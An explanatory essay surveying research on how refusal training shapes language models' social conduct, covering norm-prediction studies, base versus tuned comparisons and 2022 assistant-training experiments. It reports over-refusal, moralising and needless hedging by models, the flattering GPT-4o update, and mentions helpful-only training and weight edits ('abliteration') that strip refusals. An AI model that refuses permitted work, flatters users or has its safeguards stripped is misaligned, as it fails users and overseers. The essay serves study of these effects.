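# Do language models with less refusal training still behave in socially acceptable ways?

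## What refusal training is, and what counts as acceptable behaviour

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Refusal training, also called refusal tuning, is the part of this further training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. It is one part of safety tuning, which includes all training meant to make a model's behaviour less harmful.

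In traditional refusal training, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a model learns to treat each prompt as either safe or unsafe, and then to comply fully or decline with a line such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." This directly shapes the answer to a user who asks how to make methamphetamine, but not the answer to one who asks how to get through a breakup. A good answer to the second user is warm, offers a few practical suggestions and doesn't lecture. The model has to learn to answer that way from other parts of its training, or as a by-product of refusal training. A developer who cuts back on refusal training therefore changes the drug answer deliberately, but any change to the breakup answer would be accidental, and whether one occurs is an open question.

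### The stages that shape an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next piece of text from what came before. The model learns to predict condolence letters and abusive forum posts in the same way. The result is a base model, which only continues text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In Anthropic's summary, a base model can already serve as a rudimentary assistant, because it can continue a dialogue the way a helpful character would. If so, the model can already produce a good deal of both decent and indecent behaviour before it is trained on any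 examples of refusal.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate example answers. For ChatGPT these are "ideal responses" that humans or existing models wrote, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Training minimises the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

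where *x* is a prompt from the dataset *D*, *y* is the example answer, and π is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to each piece of that answer. The loss falls as the model gives the example a higher probability, piece by piece. A sample reply to a heartbroken user thus teaches content, length and tone all at once, for better or worse.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from example answers. A reward model (a second model that scores responses) or another source of ratings grades them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on what goes into the score. OpenAI says it scores responses on correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written behaviour guidelines, and whether users like them. In April 2025 the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings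 in an update of its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. None of the changes it names concerns refusals, but the updated model probably gave worse advice to, for example, users getting over a breakup.

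Developers can add refusal examples at either stage. In supervised fine-tuning, they add pairs of harmful prompts and refusals to the ordinary data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that refusal pairs amounting to about 5 per cent of the data are often enough to produce safe responses to about 95 per cent of toxic prompts. One experiment in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used only 80 harmful prompts, with eight short refusals in rotation as the answers, and 80 harmless prompts with normal answers from GPT-4o.

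Eight stock refusals contain very little information about how to treat people, but training on them can still teach a model more than the developer intended. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that a model trained on harmful prompts paired with refusals also learns to treat harmless wording in those prompts as a cue to refuse. This leads to over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which the model links the boilerplate opening of a refusal to the surface wording of prompts, whatever their intent. Such a model might refuse a user who asks how to kill the feelings they still have for an ex.

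OpenAI has since moved to a method in which the line between refusing and behaving well is harder to draw. For its "safe-completion" training, Yuan and colleagues score each response to a safety-related prompt for safety, *s*, and for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A full drug recipe has *s* = 0, so it gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is perfectly safe but has an *h* close to 0, so it gets almost no reward. A courteous refusal that gives its reasons and suggests somewhere to turn might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The helpfulness score explicitly counts support for the user's wellbeing and underlying goals. The team compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. On malicious prompts they were about equally safe, but the new model's safe answers scored more than a point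 higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Because a reward like this trains a model to decline and to be considerate at the same time, removing this training would also remove some training in manners. That is much less true of training on the eight stock sentences.

Developers also train models on written principles by turning them into examples or ratings. Anthropic does both with the "constitution" it wrote for Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses the principles to critique and revise its own responses during training. Anthropic also uses the document to create synthetic training data and rank responses, according to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Character training is a similar method that aims to shape a model's traits, values and manner. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a version in which researchers gave a teacher model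 a list of traits from a constitution, told it to embody them, and collected its answers as "chosen" responses. They then trained other models to favour these over "rejected" responses. The training data leaves out the list of traits, so the student models have to learn the manner without being given the instruction.

Character training is probably the stage that matters most for the breakup answer, and outsiders know the least about it. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* calls the subject largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. Anyone comparing two commercial models is mostly guessing how much character training each received.

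Finally, external safeguards are filters and classifiers that run outside the model and block inputs or outputs. They don't train the model or change its weights. They matter to anyone testing a finished product, because a blocked question about drugs looks like a refusal even if the model would have answered it.

### Three senses of acceptable behaviour

The phrase "socially acceptable" runs together three things that training can affect separately: norm knowledge, default conduct and the response to harmful requests.

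Norm knowledge is the ability to say what people consider appropriate. A social norm is a widely shared, mostly unwritten expectation about how to behave in a situation, such as not ending a ten-year relationship by text message. A model with norm knowledge will say that most people would find such a breakup hurtful. Human writing is full of such judgements, so a model should gain most of this knowledge in pretraining, and there is no obvious reason for it to depend on refusal tuning.

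Default conduct is how a model behaves on ordinary requests that neither ask for harm nor tell it how to behave. It can differ from norm knowledge, since a model may describe tact well and still lecture a user who asks about a breakup. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) has a similar notion, "how it behaves absent other instructions", and describes it at length. It says the model should never manipulate users against their own interests, should maintain their basic dignity, and should point them to emergency services when a life is at risk. It also lists faults of excessive caution, including moralising at people who did not ask for it, adding too many disclaimers, assuming bad intent, and giving a watered-down answer without saying so.

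This is one company's idea of good manners, though most of it would count as common courtesy anywhere. Clumsy refusal tuning could easily produce several of the faults on the cautious side. A model with less refusal tuning might therefore behave better by default than a more cautious version of the same model, and any fair test has to allow for that result.

Helping a poisoner is itself a gross breach of social norms. But if we judge acceptable behaviour by the response to harmful requests, the question has a trivial answer, because a model that refuses less will by construction help more poisoners. The informative evidence concerns the other two senses, though the boundary between the senses is not clean. Askell and colleagues discuss a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about medication overdoses. They think the right reply depends on where the model is running and who is likely to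 be asking. Such a question tests judgement about people as much as willingness to refuse, and a refusal rate alone does not distinguish the two.

A model can also handle harmful requests well and still behave poorly by default. Before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear). Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because its scores were good and the users who had tried it liked it.

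### Four kinds of less-refusing model

A model can end up refusing less in four ways, and each leaves it with a different amount of training in ordinary conduct.

| Kind of model | Why it refuses less | Training in ordinary conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Nobody trained it as an assistant | None beyond pretraining |
| Model with few refusal examples | The developer put little refusal data into its training | Usually the same ordinary example answers as any assistant |
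| Helpful-only model | The developer trained it to answer every request, harmful ones included | The ordinary examples, plus practice in complying with harmful requests |
| Refusal-ablated model (often called "abliterated") | Someone edited the finished weights to suppress refusals | Everything the original model had, minus whatever the edit damages |

Findings about one kind of model do not carry over to another without further argument. If a base model responds to the breakup question with something cruel, the most likely explanation is that it continued the text the way a stranger on a forum might have. It has had no refusal training, but it has had no other training in how to behave either, so the cruel response is almost no evidence about the effects of refusal training.

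A model trained on few refusal examples makes a much fairer comparison, as long as it refuses less. If a model will often refuse most toxic prompts when refusals make up 5 per cent of its training data, a developer who cuts them from 20 per cent to 10 may end up with a model that refuses just as often. Studies need to report how often the model refuses as well as how many refusal examples it was trained on.

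Helpful-only models are actively trained not to refuse. Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, remove refusals from ordinary training data, then add new pairs of answers in which the refusal is the one the model should learn to avoid. OpenAI has built models of this kind for internal research, including a helpful-only GPT-4o that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. If such a model treats people badly, the cause could be the missing refusals or the training in compliance, and each would need a different remedy. A low refusal rate also doesn't show how a model treats people. Ko and colleagues test their model for general capability, for avoiding refusals, and for judging harmful answers fairly under a given policy, but none of these tests measures social conduct.

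A refusal-ablated model went through full refusal tuning and lost its refusals afterwards, so it may still have whatever else that tuning taught it. If such a model behaves acceptably, that would show that acceptable behaviour can survive the removal of refusals, at least if the edit has no side effects of its own, but not that a developer could have skipped refusal tuning and got the same behaviour.

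### A separate habit, or part of a character

Two simple hypotheses lead to different predictions about how a model with less refusal training will behave. On the separate-habit hypothesis, refusal is a thin layer over conduct that the model learned elsewhere, and certain prompts trigger a stock reply. Without that layer, the model would answer the drug question, probably in the same polite tone as before, and its breakup answer would not change. Many refusal datasets are small and repetitive, which fits this hypothesis. So does work cited by Wang and colleagues, which suggests that a few directions in a model's internal activity are enough to characterise a broad behaviour such as refusing.

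The bound-up hypothesis holds that a model which learns to refuse, or to stop refusing, also learns something about what sort of character it is playing. The persona account of Marks and colleagues suggests the same, since it treats later training as selecting a character, and a character has more than one trait. Askell and colleagues write that training in even quite narrow behaviour "often has broad effects", and their example resembles the breakup case. A model taught always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even where this does the person no good, may conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. They present this as their present understanding and as a risk, and they report no experiment in the passage.

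The bound-up hypothesis does not predict which way a model's conduct will change. A model trained to answer everything might take on the character of someone who does not care what happens to people, or just as easily that of a frank friend who trusts adults with information. Only tests of the model's default conduct can show which character it has taken on.

Both hypotheses could also be right, but about different models. Refusal looks like a separate habit when a model is trained on eight stock refusals in rotation, and much more like part of its character when one reward scores safety and consideration together. If an engineer can remove refusals from a finished model and leave its manners intact, the two are separable in that model, but the refusal examples may still have helped to form those manners during training. The only way to find out is to train models with different numbers of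 refusal examples and compare them.

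## Tests of what models know about social norms

Knowledge of social norms is the easiest part of acceptable behaviour to test, because researchers can ask a model what people consider appropriate and compare its answer with people's own answers. The most detailed tests so far cover everyday behaviour in the United States.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church, to make 555 scenarios. They recruited 555 American participants (the matching number is a coincidence), who each rated the appropriateness of the behaviour in 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They treated each scenario's average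 rating as the norm. They then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, five times per scenario to estimate the average rating that American respondents would give, and averaged its answers.

They scored people and model by the same measure, the mean absolute error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,r_i - \bar r_i\,\right|$$

Here *r* is the rating that a person or the model gave to scenario *i*, *r̄* is the average human rating of that scenario, and *n* is the number of scenarios. For example, people rated reading in church 6.43 on average, so a participant who gave it an 8 was off by 1.57. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 and was off by 3.70, one of its largest errors. The researchers suspect that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the model's estimate fits someone reading a novel. Across all 555 scenarios, though, the model's average error was only 0.68, lower than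 any participant's.

The model's estimates also accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average ratings between scenarios (R² = 0.89). Since participants could answer only in whole numbers, the researchers repeated the comparison with the model's estimates rounded, and the model still did better than 553 of the 555 people. In August 2025 they ran the same test on three newer models.

| Model | Mean error | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with rounded answers |
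|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 was the best of the four models at predicting which behaviours people find more appropriate than others (R² = 0.91), but its predictions of the exact ratings had a larger average error than GPT-4.5's.

The model had to predict an average, while the participants gave their own opinions, so a person with a sincere minority view about chewing gum on a bus was counted as wrong. Strimling and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that people judging appropriateness mostly report a shared standard and only partly express personal taste. That is plausible, but it would be better to give the models and the people the same task. A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday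 norms*, did this by having both six models and 320 people estimate what the population thinks. The models clearly beat the average person. Many people gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even though they were asked for an average.

The follow-up also found that different models make the same mistakes. The 2025 study had already pointed that way, with correlations between the errors of any two models running from 0.29 to 0.60. Shared errors limit what anyone can gain by pooling models. If each of *n* models has errors with variance σ², and any two models' errors correlate at ρ, the variance of their average is

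$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Because the models' errors have a correlation (ρ) of about 0.5, averaging four models reduces the typical error by only a fifth, whereas averaging four people with uncorrelated errors would halve it. So in the follow-up, pooling models helped very little. Pooling people helped a great deal, and mixtures of people and models did best.

These shared mistakes suggest that the models' knowledge of social norms comes from the human writing they were trained on. All four models in the 2025 study overrated kissing at the cinema, for instance. People rated it 4.57 and the models rated it between 6.1 and 7.5, which the researchers tentatively attribute to how books and films portray cinema dates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their assistants differently but start from much the same body of human writing, so that writing is the more likely source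 of an error common to all their models.

The study by Strimling and colleagues is only a clue, because none of its four models had light safety tuning. All are commercial assistants whose developers train them to decline harmful requests. Strimling and colleagues conclude that a model can learn norms from text alone, but their models had also been trained on human feedback, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. The results show that a model can have both full safety tuning and excellent norm knowledge, but not whether a model with less safety tuning would do worse, better or the same. Finding out would require giving the 555 scenarios to a base model or a helpful-only model, which would not be hard.

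A high score on everyday scenarios also leaves a good deal of social knowledge untested. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) tested whether models can predict how onlookers react when someone breaks a norm. People mostly favoured restraint, while the models leaned heavily towards gossip and verbal confrontation as the appropriate reactions. When the onlooker was a stranger, however, the closed commercial models and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS moved towards doing nothing. A model with this bias could know that it is rude to take credit for a colleague's work and still give poor advice about how to respond.

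In the same study, all the open-source models rated situations higher than people did for both wrongness and social appropriateness. The closed models other than Claude came close to the human ratings. This difference can't be attributed to safety tuning, because open and closed models also differ in size, data and nearly everything else, and Claude, the exception among the closed models, comes from a company that does a lot of safety tuning.

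### Base models and their tuned versions

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often release both a base model and an instruction-tuned version, which is the same model after training as an assistant. Comparing the two is the easiest way to see what a model was like before any safety tuning. But the instruction-tuned version has had other training besides refusal tuning, so a difference in behaviour is weak evidence about the effect of refusal tuning. Finding little difference is more informative, because if all the training together changed little, refusal tuning probably changed little too, unless the effects of different parts of the training cancelled out.

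*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) compared seven such pairs of models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Each pair of phrases concerned morality, etiquette, prudence, taste or evidence. Five annotators who did not know the intended labels checked which of these standards each pair was about. The researchers then gave the models a phrase followed by "is morally", or just "is", and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to approving words like "acceptable" and disapproving words like "wrong".

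The base models had a good deal of basic knowledge about norms. All 14 scored acceptable behaviour above unacceptable behaviour on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing test of moral judgement. In the weakest case, a randomly chosen acceptable scenario outscored a randomly chosen unacceptable one 73 per cent of the time, and the typical figure was around 90 per cent. Given five worked examples, every model could also identify which of the five standards a phrase concerned, matching the annotators on 81 to 92 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. So a model can distinguish bad manners from bad morals before any refusal training. These tests are easy, though, since recognising that it is worse to mock a crying child than to comfort one is much easier than predicting that Americans rate reading in church at 6.43.

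The study's main subject is where inside a model these verdicts come from. It looks at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words in a prompt to later ones. To measure what a head contributes, the researchers ran a model on the worse phrase ("mocking") but copied in that one head's output from the run on the better phrase ("comforting"), then recorded how far the verdict moved. They repeated this for every head and turned the results into shares:

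$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

where *e* is the effect of head *h* on pair *i*. If copying one head moves the verdict by 0.02 and the effects of all the heads add up to 0.40, that head has a share of 5 per cent.

Training as an assistant hardly changed how these shares are spread over the heads. On the moral pairs the researchers first used to search for the relevant heads, the correlation between the patterns in each base model and its tuned version was 0.87 to 0.97. On new pairs, it was 0.88 to 0.96 for six of the seven models and 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B. The size of the effects changed more. After tuning, the heads' combined effect on the moral verdict was 48 per cent smaller in the smallest Llama model and 46 per cent smaller in the smallest Qwen model, but 20 per cent larger in the largest Qwen model. Tuning seems to change the strength of a verdict more than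 how the model reaches it.

Liga and colleagues gave the tuned models raw text without their usual chat format. This probably makes a tuned model behave more like its base model than it would in a conversation, so the comparison may understate the effect of tuning. The models are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

In each model, the ten attention heads that mattered most for moral verdicts carried about the same share of the effect for etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence as for morality. The ratio between the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. If a model evaluates theft and rudeness with the same components, training that changed how it evaluates theft could easily change how it evaluates rudeness. That would support the hypothesis that refusal is part of a model's character rather than a separate habit. But a model might learn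 to refuse without changing how it evaluates anything, and the study did not test refusals.

Tuning has a more visible effect on what models recommend when a norm conflicts with what somebody wants. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) uses 318,720 test items built from such scenarios. For example, a guest at an Indian dinner wants to start while the food is hot, but custom is to wait for the host. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. After instruction tuning, Llama shifted a lot towards allowing the preference, and Qwen shifted slightly the same way. DeepSeek and Mistral shifted towards the norm, Mistral more than DeepSeek.

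These results suggest that safety tuning does not make models conformist. Llama moved away from conformity, although its developer, Meta, describes the tuned model as trained for helpfulness and safety. Mistral's model, which has no moderation mechanisms according to the company's documentation, stuck to norms most rigidly of the six tuned models in the main comparison. It almost always chose the custom, even when both guest and host would rather have ignored it.

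This is at least a counterexample to the idea that a model with little safety tuning will disregard social norms, though a weak one. The description "no moderation mechanisms" leaves open how many refusals were in the training data, and Borah and colleagues treat the comparison of documentation as exploratory. Mistral's answer is also not obviously the better-mannered one, because telling two people to keep up a custom that neither of them wants is usually poor advice.

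### Knowing a norm and following it

People often don't do what they know they should, so psychologists distinguish between what people approve of and what they do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) applied that distinction to six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each scenario, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes range from padding an expense claim by $20 to beating someone so badly that they need hospital care. The researchers then asked one of three questions: is it right to report it, do people report it, or do you report it? The variations produced 1,296 prompts.

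In more than 90 per cent of cases on average, the models answered that reporting the culprit is right, and they answered about as often that they would do it themselves. But they predicted that people would report the culprit only about half the time, and less often the closer the culprit was to them. When OpenAI's o3-mini was given a case in which someone's best friend burgles a house, it answered that it is right to report the friend and that people don't, because of loyalty. These models can evidently describe how loyalty affects people's choices, but loyalty has little influence on the choices they state as their own.

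The models did follow a norm here, the one they called right, but they disregarded their own account of how people behave. A user who asks whether to report her brother over a $20 expense claim might get an answer that follows the rules but that almost nobody she knows would act on. Whether that is a fault depends on the case, since a model that copied human behaviour would also fail to report some serious assaults. It is also unclear whether the models predict human behaviour accurately. Their predictions closely matched the judgements of four annotators on 80 of the scenarios, but the annotators were asked whether a case should be reported, not whether people would report it.

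The researchers suspect that post-training pushes models towards the answer that sounds right. They compared four versions of OLMo, an open model, in two sizes and with two kinds of post-training, one for following instructions and one for step-by-step reasoning. The results varied widely. One version called reporting right 99 per cent of the time, chose it 99 per cent of the time and expected it of people 78 per cent of the time. Another called reporting right 84 per cent of the time, but chose it only 53 per cent of the time and expected it of people 11 per cent of the time.

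The OLMo comparison shows that a model's stated decisions can differ from its stated norms, and that the gap varies with post-training and size. It doesn't test the effect of less safety tuning, because the researchers left out base models, which don't follow instructions reliably enough for the test. Answering "yes" to "do you report it?" is also only a statement, and questionnaires are weak evidence of how a model acts.

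### Whose standard applies

All of these tests compare models with a human standard, and people do not agree on one. The 555-scenario test uses American opinion, and the researchers warn that models may do worse on other societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested this using a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios. The models underestimated how much societies differ and got some of the differences wrong.

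People disagree within countries as well. Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 of their dilemmas, including both what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country, perhaps because locals see exceptions to rules that look simple to outsiders. The models often picked the majority's answer but were poor at identifying which cases divide people. The best of them, GPT-5.4 mini, reached a correlation of only 0.24 with human disagreement.

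The results also depended on the question format. Llama and GPT-5.4 mini were the most permissive models in the main test, but on these survey questions they chose the cultural norm more often than people did. A researcher who used only one format could have judged the same model too lax or too strict, depending on which one.

People may also hold a model to a different standard from the one they apply to each other. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with two economic games. The first experiment, with 1,153 people in the UK, used the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split £10 and the other has to accept the result. Half the participants judged splits made by a person, and half judged splits made by a language model after a person had delegated the decision to it. They rated all 11 possible splits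 from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and could earn a bonus if their rating matched the most common one. The bonus gave them a reason to report the norm as they thought others saw it, rather than their own preferences.

People rated the equal split as the most appropriate choice for both a person and a model, so the norm was the same. But they rated the model's decision as less appropriate than the same decision by a person in eight of the 11 cases, including the equal split. The largest drop was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, when the model kept £6 for its owner and gave £4 away. Only the most generous splits, which gave the other player £8 or more, showed no significant difference.

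The US experiment, with 1,505 people, used the Ultimatum Game, in which the second player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. Rejecting an unfair offer enforces a norm at the player's own expense. Participants found rejections by a model no less appropriate than rejections by a person, although the researchers had expected them to object to a machine enforcing the norm. Participants also thought it more acceptable for a person to reject an offer from a model than one from another person, but only when the offer was generous, at six or more out of ten.

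These experiments suggest that anyone testing a model with less refusal training can reasonably use the norms people apply to each other as a guide to what the model should do, but that people will judge the model slightly more harshly than those norms imply. In both experiments, a model divides small sums of money on somebody's behalf. Neither involved advice, and people may well expect something different from a model that advises them on a breakup.

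## Experiments that vary the amount and kind of safety training

One way to test how refusal training affects a model's manners is to train several models alike except for their safety training and compare how they behave. This is more direct than comparing commercial assistants, which differ in too many other ways for the comparison to reveal much. Experiments that roughly follow this design go back to 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic were still working out how to turn a base model into an assistant.

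### Two experiments from 2022

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, came close to being an assistant without refusal training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a base model, and trained it first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning on rankings of answers. About 40 contractors wrote the examples and ranked the answers. Training put helpfulness to the user first, even when the user asked for something harmful, because deciding what a model should decline raised design questions that the team left for later. The contractors still took toxic and biased language into account, so the model had some training in decency. But it usually did what users told it to, even when that could cause harm.

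The researchers gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT the openings of texts, many of them hostile, and scored how toxic the continuations were. When both models were told to be safe and respectful, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic. Human ratings on 1,729 prompts confirmed both results. When both were told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training had apparently made the model better at following instructions about how to behave, but had not made it less toxic when it had no such instructions.

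InstructGPT did better on real requests than on continuing hostile text, which is an odd task for an assistant. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and more often judged them appropriate for a customer assistant. They also recorded whether an answer denigrated a protected group, gave harmful advice or failed to discourage self-harm, but such answers were too rare to show a significant difference between the models. This is mildly reassuring about default behaviour, since a model with next to no refusal training seldom gave such answers to ordinary requests. But more than half of the requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which probably gave it few opportunities to do so.

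InstructGPT also had a fault that looks like a product of safety training. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters. If so, excessive caution can come from ordinary feedback, and a developer who removed every refusal from the training data might still get a model that hedges.

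Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 shows the effect of assistant training without much refusal training, but not what refusal training adds, because neither model had much of it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic experiment that came closer, using two separate sets of human judgements. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. For the harmlessness set, they tried to get the model to use toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer.

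The team then trained some models on only the helpfulness judgements and others on both sets. The helpfulness-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. The models trained on both sets were much less harmful and still very helpful. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from the same company, repeats the comparison and describes the gain in harmlessness as significant.

This is a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's, but the harmlessness judgements cover more than refusals. A model loses points for helping with a robbery and for swearing at someone who provokes it, so a helpfulness-only model that scores badly may be complying with harmful requests, being rude, or both. The score also comes from conversations with people who were trying to get a bad answer, so it is weak evidence of how the model treats someone who asks politely for advice.

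Bai and colleagues found that the two sets of judgements conflict. A preference model (their name for a reward model) trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other. This is probably because the safest answer to a provocation is often evasive, and an evasive answer is a bad one when somebody wants help. Larger preference models trained on both sets handled the conflict better.

The team also noticed that the harmlessness conversations got worse as they went on, because crowdworkers kept choosing the more harmful answer. The researchers thought this data was useful for exploring bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. Leaving out data of this kind would remove many examples of what a model should avoid, but few examples of good behaviour.

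### Refusals that come from pretraining

Base models refuse some harmful requests even without refusal training, so experiments that vary the amount of this training don't start from a model that never refuses. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat models built on them. The base models refused 48 per cent of the requests on average, and the chat models 90 per cent. Both kinds refused 3 per cent of harmless requests. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so they probably missed some refusals.

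One explanation is that the base models' training data included ChatGPT's refusals. Two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, when many of its answers were already on the web. Commenters on the post said that developers now also filter pretraining data and mix in synthetic text, and doubted that such models were base models in the old sense. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, is a better test of this explanation because nearly all its training data dates from before ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests.

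How the models refused matters more here than how often. LLaMA 1 tended to refuse briefly and bluntly, whereas Vicuna, the chat model built on it, gave long, moralistic explanations. In this case, at least, the model could refuse before assistant training, and the moralizing came with the later training. This comparison is an impression from reading the answers rather than a measurement, and LLaMA 1's answers were often poor overall.

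The wording of the prompt has a large effect on how often base models refuse, so the exact percentages mean little. The discussion under the post includes a check on Pythia 12B, an older model whose training data is public. It refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. When the prompt opened by describing a conversation with an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them, although in many cases it claimed not to understand or not to be able to help. One commenter suggested that a base model would predict far fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". If that is right, pretraining links the word "assistant" with both politeness and refusal before anyone adds refusal examples.

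An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested how much a model needs to learn from refusal examples. They removed the requests from the usual pairs of requests and answers, and trained models on the answers alone. These models still mostly answered requests sensibly. Human evaluators accepted 90 per cent of the answers from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, averaged over three training sets. In a direct comparison using a Llama model and LIMA, a training set of 1,000 curated pairs of requests and answers, evaluators rated this method and ordinary fine-tuning as tied in 82 per cent of cases. They preferred ordinary fine-tuning in 13 per cent and training on answers alone in 5 per cent.

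For the safety experiment, the researchers added 0, 100, 200 or 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary answers, so refusals made up at most a third of the data. The refusals came from the safety dataset by Bianchi and colleagues, and each explained why the assistant was declining. The researchers trained one series of models on the unsafe requests and the refusals, and another on the refusals alone. They then tested both series on unsafe requests from four collections, along with harmless requests that sound unsafe. Another language model classified the answers as refusals or compliance, and its labels matched human labels for 98 per cent of the 120 answers checked.

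The models that had seen only refusals learned to refuse unsafe requests. They needed more examples than the models that had also seen the requests, but ended up refusing nearly as often. Both series refused harmless requests at similar rates. A model that has never seen an unsafe request paired with a refusal can only tell which requests to refuse if it already recognises unsafe ones from pretraining. The refusal examples mostly teach it that this assistant declines some requests.

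This suggests that cutting refusal examples does not remove the model's ability to recognise danger or distress, which good advice depends on as much as refusals do. It does not show whether the model still acts on what it recognises. An and colleagues measured refusals and false refusals at each number of examples. They also rated the helpfulness, clarity and engagement of answers from models without the added refusals, but did not otherwise measure how the models treated people. They name sycophancy and social bias as subjects for later work.

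### What a reward model learns to prefer

An assistant trained without refusal examples might still learn decent behaviour from a reward model that scores it highly.

A reward model usually learns from pairs. The contractors for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

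where *r* is the reward model's score, *y*<sub>w</sub> is the answer that people preferred, *y*<sub>l</sub> is the other one, and σ turns the difference between their scores into a probability. Suppose people prefer a kind answer about a breakup to a lecture. If the reward model scores the kind answer 2 and the lecture 0.5, it gives the human choice a probability of about 82 per cent and the loss is 0.20. If it has the scores the other way round, the loss is 1.70, and training will push them apart in the right direction. Nothing in the formula mentions harm or refusal. A reward model learns whatever distinguishes the answers people like from the ones they don't.

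Pairs of OpenAI's contractors made the same choice about 73 per cent of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose choices they had not been trained on about 70 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the reward as the model moved further from the version trained on example answers. The model therefore probably keeps the tone of those examples unless the reward model scores another tone much higher.

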